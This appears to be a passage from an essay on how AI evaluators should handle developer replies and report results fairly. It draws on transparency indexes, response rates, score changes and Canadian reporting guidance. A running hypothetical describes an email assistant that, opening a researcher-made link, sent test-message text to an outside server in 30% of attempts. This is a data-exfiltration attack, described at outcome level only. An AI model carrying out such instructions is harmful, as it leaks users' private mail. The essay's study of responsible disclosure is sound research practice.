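| AI Agent Index, 2025 | Corrections to 45 fields of information about each product | 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Answers to a survey | 5 of 9 companies |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest procedure. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. Companies had four weeks to prepare their reports and could ask for up to two more. Some companies that declined gave reasons, and one said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues prepared reports themselves for six companies that hadn't sent one, including Anthropic and xAI, so a company that refused to take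 part still received a score.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. All 13 companies, including those that had sent no report, then received their draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Many exchanged emails or met with the researchers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated what they had disclosed on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The companies also saw the final reports before release but could not stop publication.

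The final average was 40.69, so the draft average must have been about 31. Nearly a quarter of the final points therefore came from this last phase, apart from a few changes the researchers made to keep scoring consistent. The two scorers had evidently not found everything, even though they agreed closely.

The large rise in transparency scores is weak evidence of how often a developer's reply would correct a security finding. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a company can raise its score by disclosing something new. The average doesn't separate new disclosures from corrections of researchers' errors, so it doesn't show that the drafts were wrong by a quarter. In a security study, a company's email can't change how often an attack worked in a test already run, though it may change what the researcher should infer from the result.

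Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) received much less response from companies for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They documented 30 AI agents from public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, which described the agents without scoring them. They included the few substantive comments they received and still accept corrections through a form. They attribute the previous edition's higher response rate to its academic groups, which replied more often. This fits the view that asking small developers is more useful than asking large ones, but the two editions also differ in other ways.

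The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how they manage the risks of AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts based the grades on public documents and survey answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to the survey. Five of eight companies had taken part in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A survey lets a company supply facts before the experts judge it, but the company can't know from the questions what the experts will hold against it. Fairness therefore seems to give the company a stronger claim to see and contest a draft score than to receive a survey.

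### When only some companies reply

Developers' replies can make individual entries in an index more accurate but comparisons between companies less fair. Suppose two companies disclose the same things, and researchers overlook ten points' worth of documents from each. If only one company points this out, the index will wrongly show it ten points ahead.

Wan and colleagues report that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more score considerably higher. Their figures imply an average of about 54 for the seven companies that sent reports and about 25 for the six that didn't. Much of this gap probably reflects a real difference in openness, because a company that likes to disclose information will also tend to answer researchers. But some of it may reflect the effort companies put into the index. AI21 Labs' score rose 19 points after its draft, to 66. Without that rise, it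 would have been 47, almost level with Anthropic's final 46, though Anthropic's score may also have risen after its draft.

If researchers refused to hear from any company, they would still favour some companies over others, because some companies' documents are easier to find, particularly those in English. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker look for material from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but acknowledge that they may have missed some. They also had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the humans found material that the agent had missed for eight. People still had to check the agent's findings, but a second search like this could partly make up for a company's silence.

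Publishing the draft score beside the final one and marking which companies replied would help readers see how much of any difference in scores appeared only after the companies got in touch. Staufer and colleagues sensibly write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. They found nothing for 227 of their 1,350 fields. Treating all of these as missing features would be unfair to companies that had the features but hadn't described them.

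In a security comparison, the danger is that one company persuades the researcher to test its product more leniently. If she tries the same attack on five email assistants and one developer recommends a safer setting, she shouldn't rerun the test for that product alone. She could test all five with their developers' recommended settings and report those results beside the results for the default settings. If she doesn't have time, she should keep the original comparison and include the developer's recommendation beside it.

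### How to report fairly without asking

A researcher who doesn't consult the developer can still be fair to it by making her claims easy to check. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recent guidance from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method, the system's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any ties to the developer. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 doesn't show that another model is better.

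Wan and colleagues give a good example of disclosing a tie to a company under study. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, while the paper, which covers Google, was in preparation. They disclose this on the first page and name the colleague who reviewed Klyman's work. They also say that the scores were final and Klyman's involvement had ended by the time the job began.

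Most reports of AI tests fall well short of ISED Canada's advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer's report could be paired with an outsider's, the outsiders had given 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Developers who complain that an outside study used the wrong settings may be right, but they should also publish their own settings.

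Reuel and colleagues also found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. An outsider whose result differs from the developer's hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but without the settings nobody can tell whether the two ran the same test.

The researcher with the leaking email assistant might be tempted to write:

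> The assistant leaks its users' private email, and its developer has ignored the danger.

She tested one account and knows nothing about what the developer did. A fairer version would be:

> On 3 November 2026, we used a personal account with the default settings to open a link we had made. In 12 of 40 attempts (30%, 95% confidence interval 18% to 45%), the assistant sent text from our own test messages to our server. We used the public website and could not see the model's version number or the company's servers. We did not test business accounts. We do not know whether the company was aware of the flaw. Our estimate would be too high for customers whose settings block outside links, and out of date if the company has since changed the model.

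The rewrite is longer and less dramatic, but still alarming enough to make a reader disconnect a mailbox. The developer can also see exactly what to dispute. If the company says it has a filter, readers can see that the attack got past whatever was running on 3 November, and if it says business customers are safe, they can see that the study didn't claim otherwise. The headline and summary need the same care, since many people will read nothing else.

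A researcher should say whether she contacted the developer, when, and what it replied. If she didn't, a short reason, such as an attack already under way, is usually enough. A researcher who fears retaliation may not be able to give her reason safely, so readers shouldn't treat an unexplained "we did not contact the company" as an admission of bad faith.

A researcher can withhold details that would help attackers, as ISED Canada advises, and send those details to the developer without inviting comment on her conclusions.

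Finally, she should say where to send corrections and publish the ones she accepts, with dates. Corrections are a poorer remedy than a reply in advance because, as Kaufman points out, many readers never come back. They work best at the top of the original page, where new readers will see them, and she can also write to journalists who repeated the error. This is probably enough for a slightly wrong success rate, but not for a false claim that a named engineer hid a flaw, so she should nearly always ask for a reply before publishing an accusation like that.
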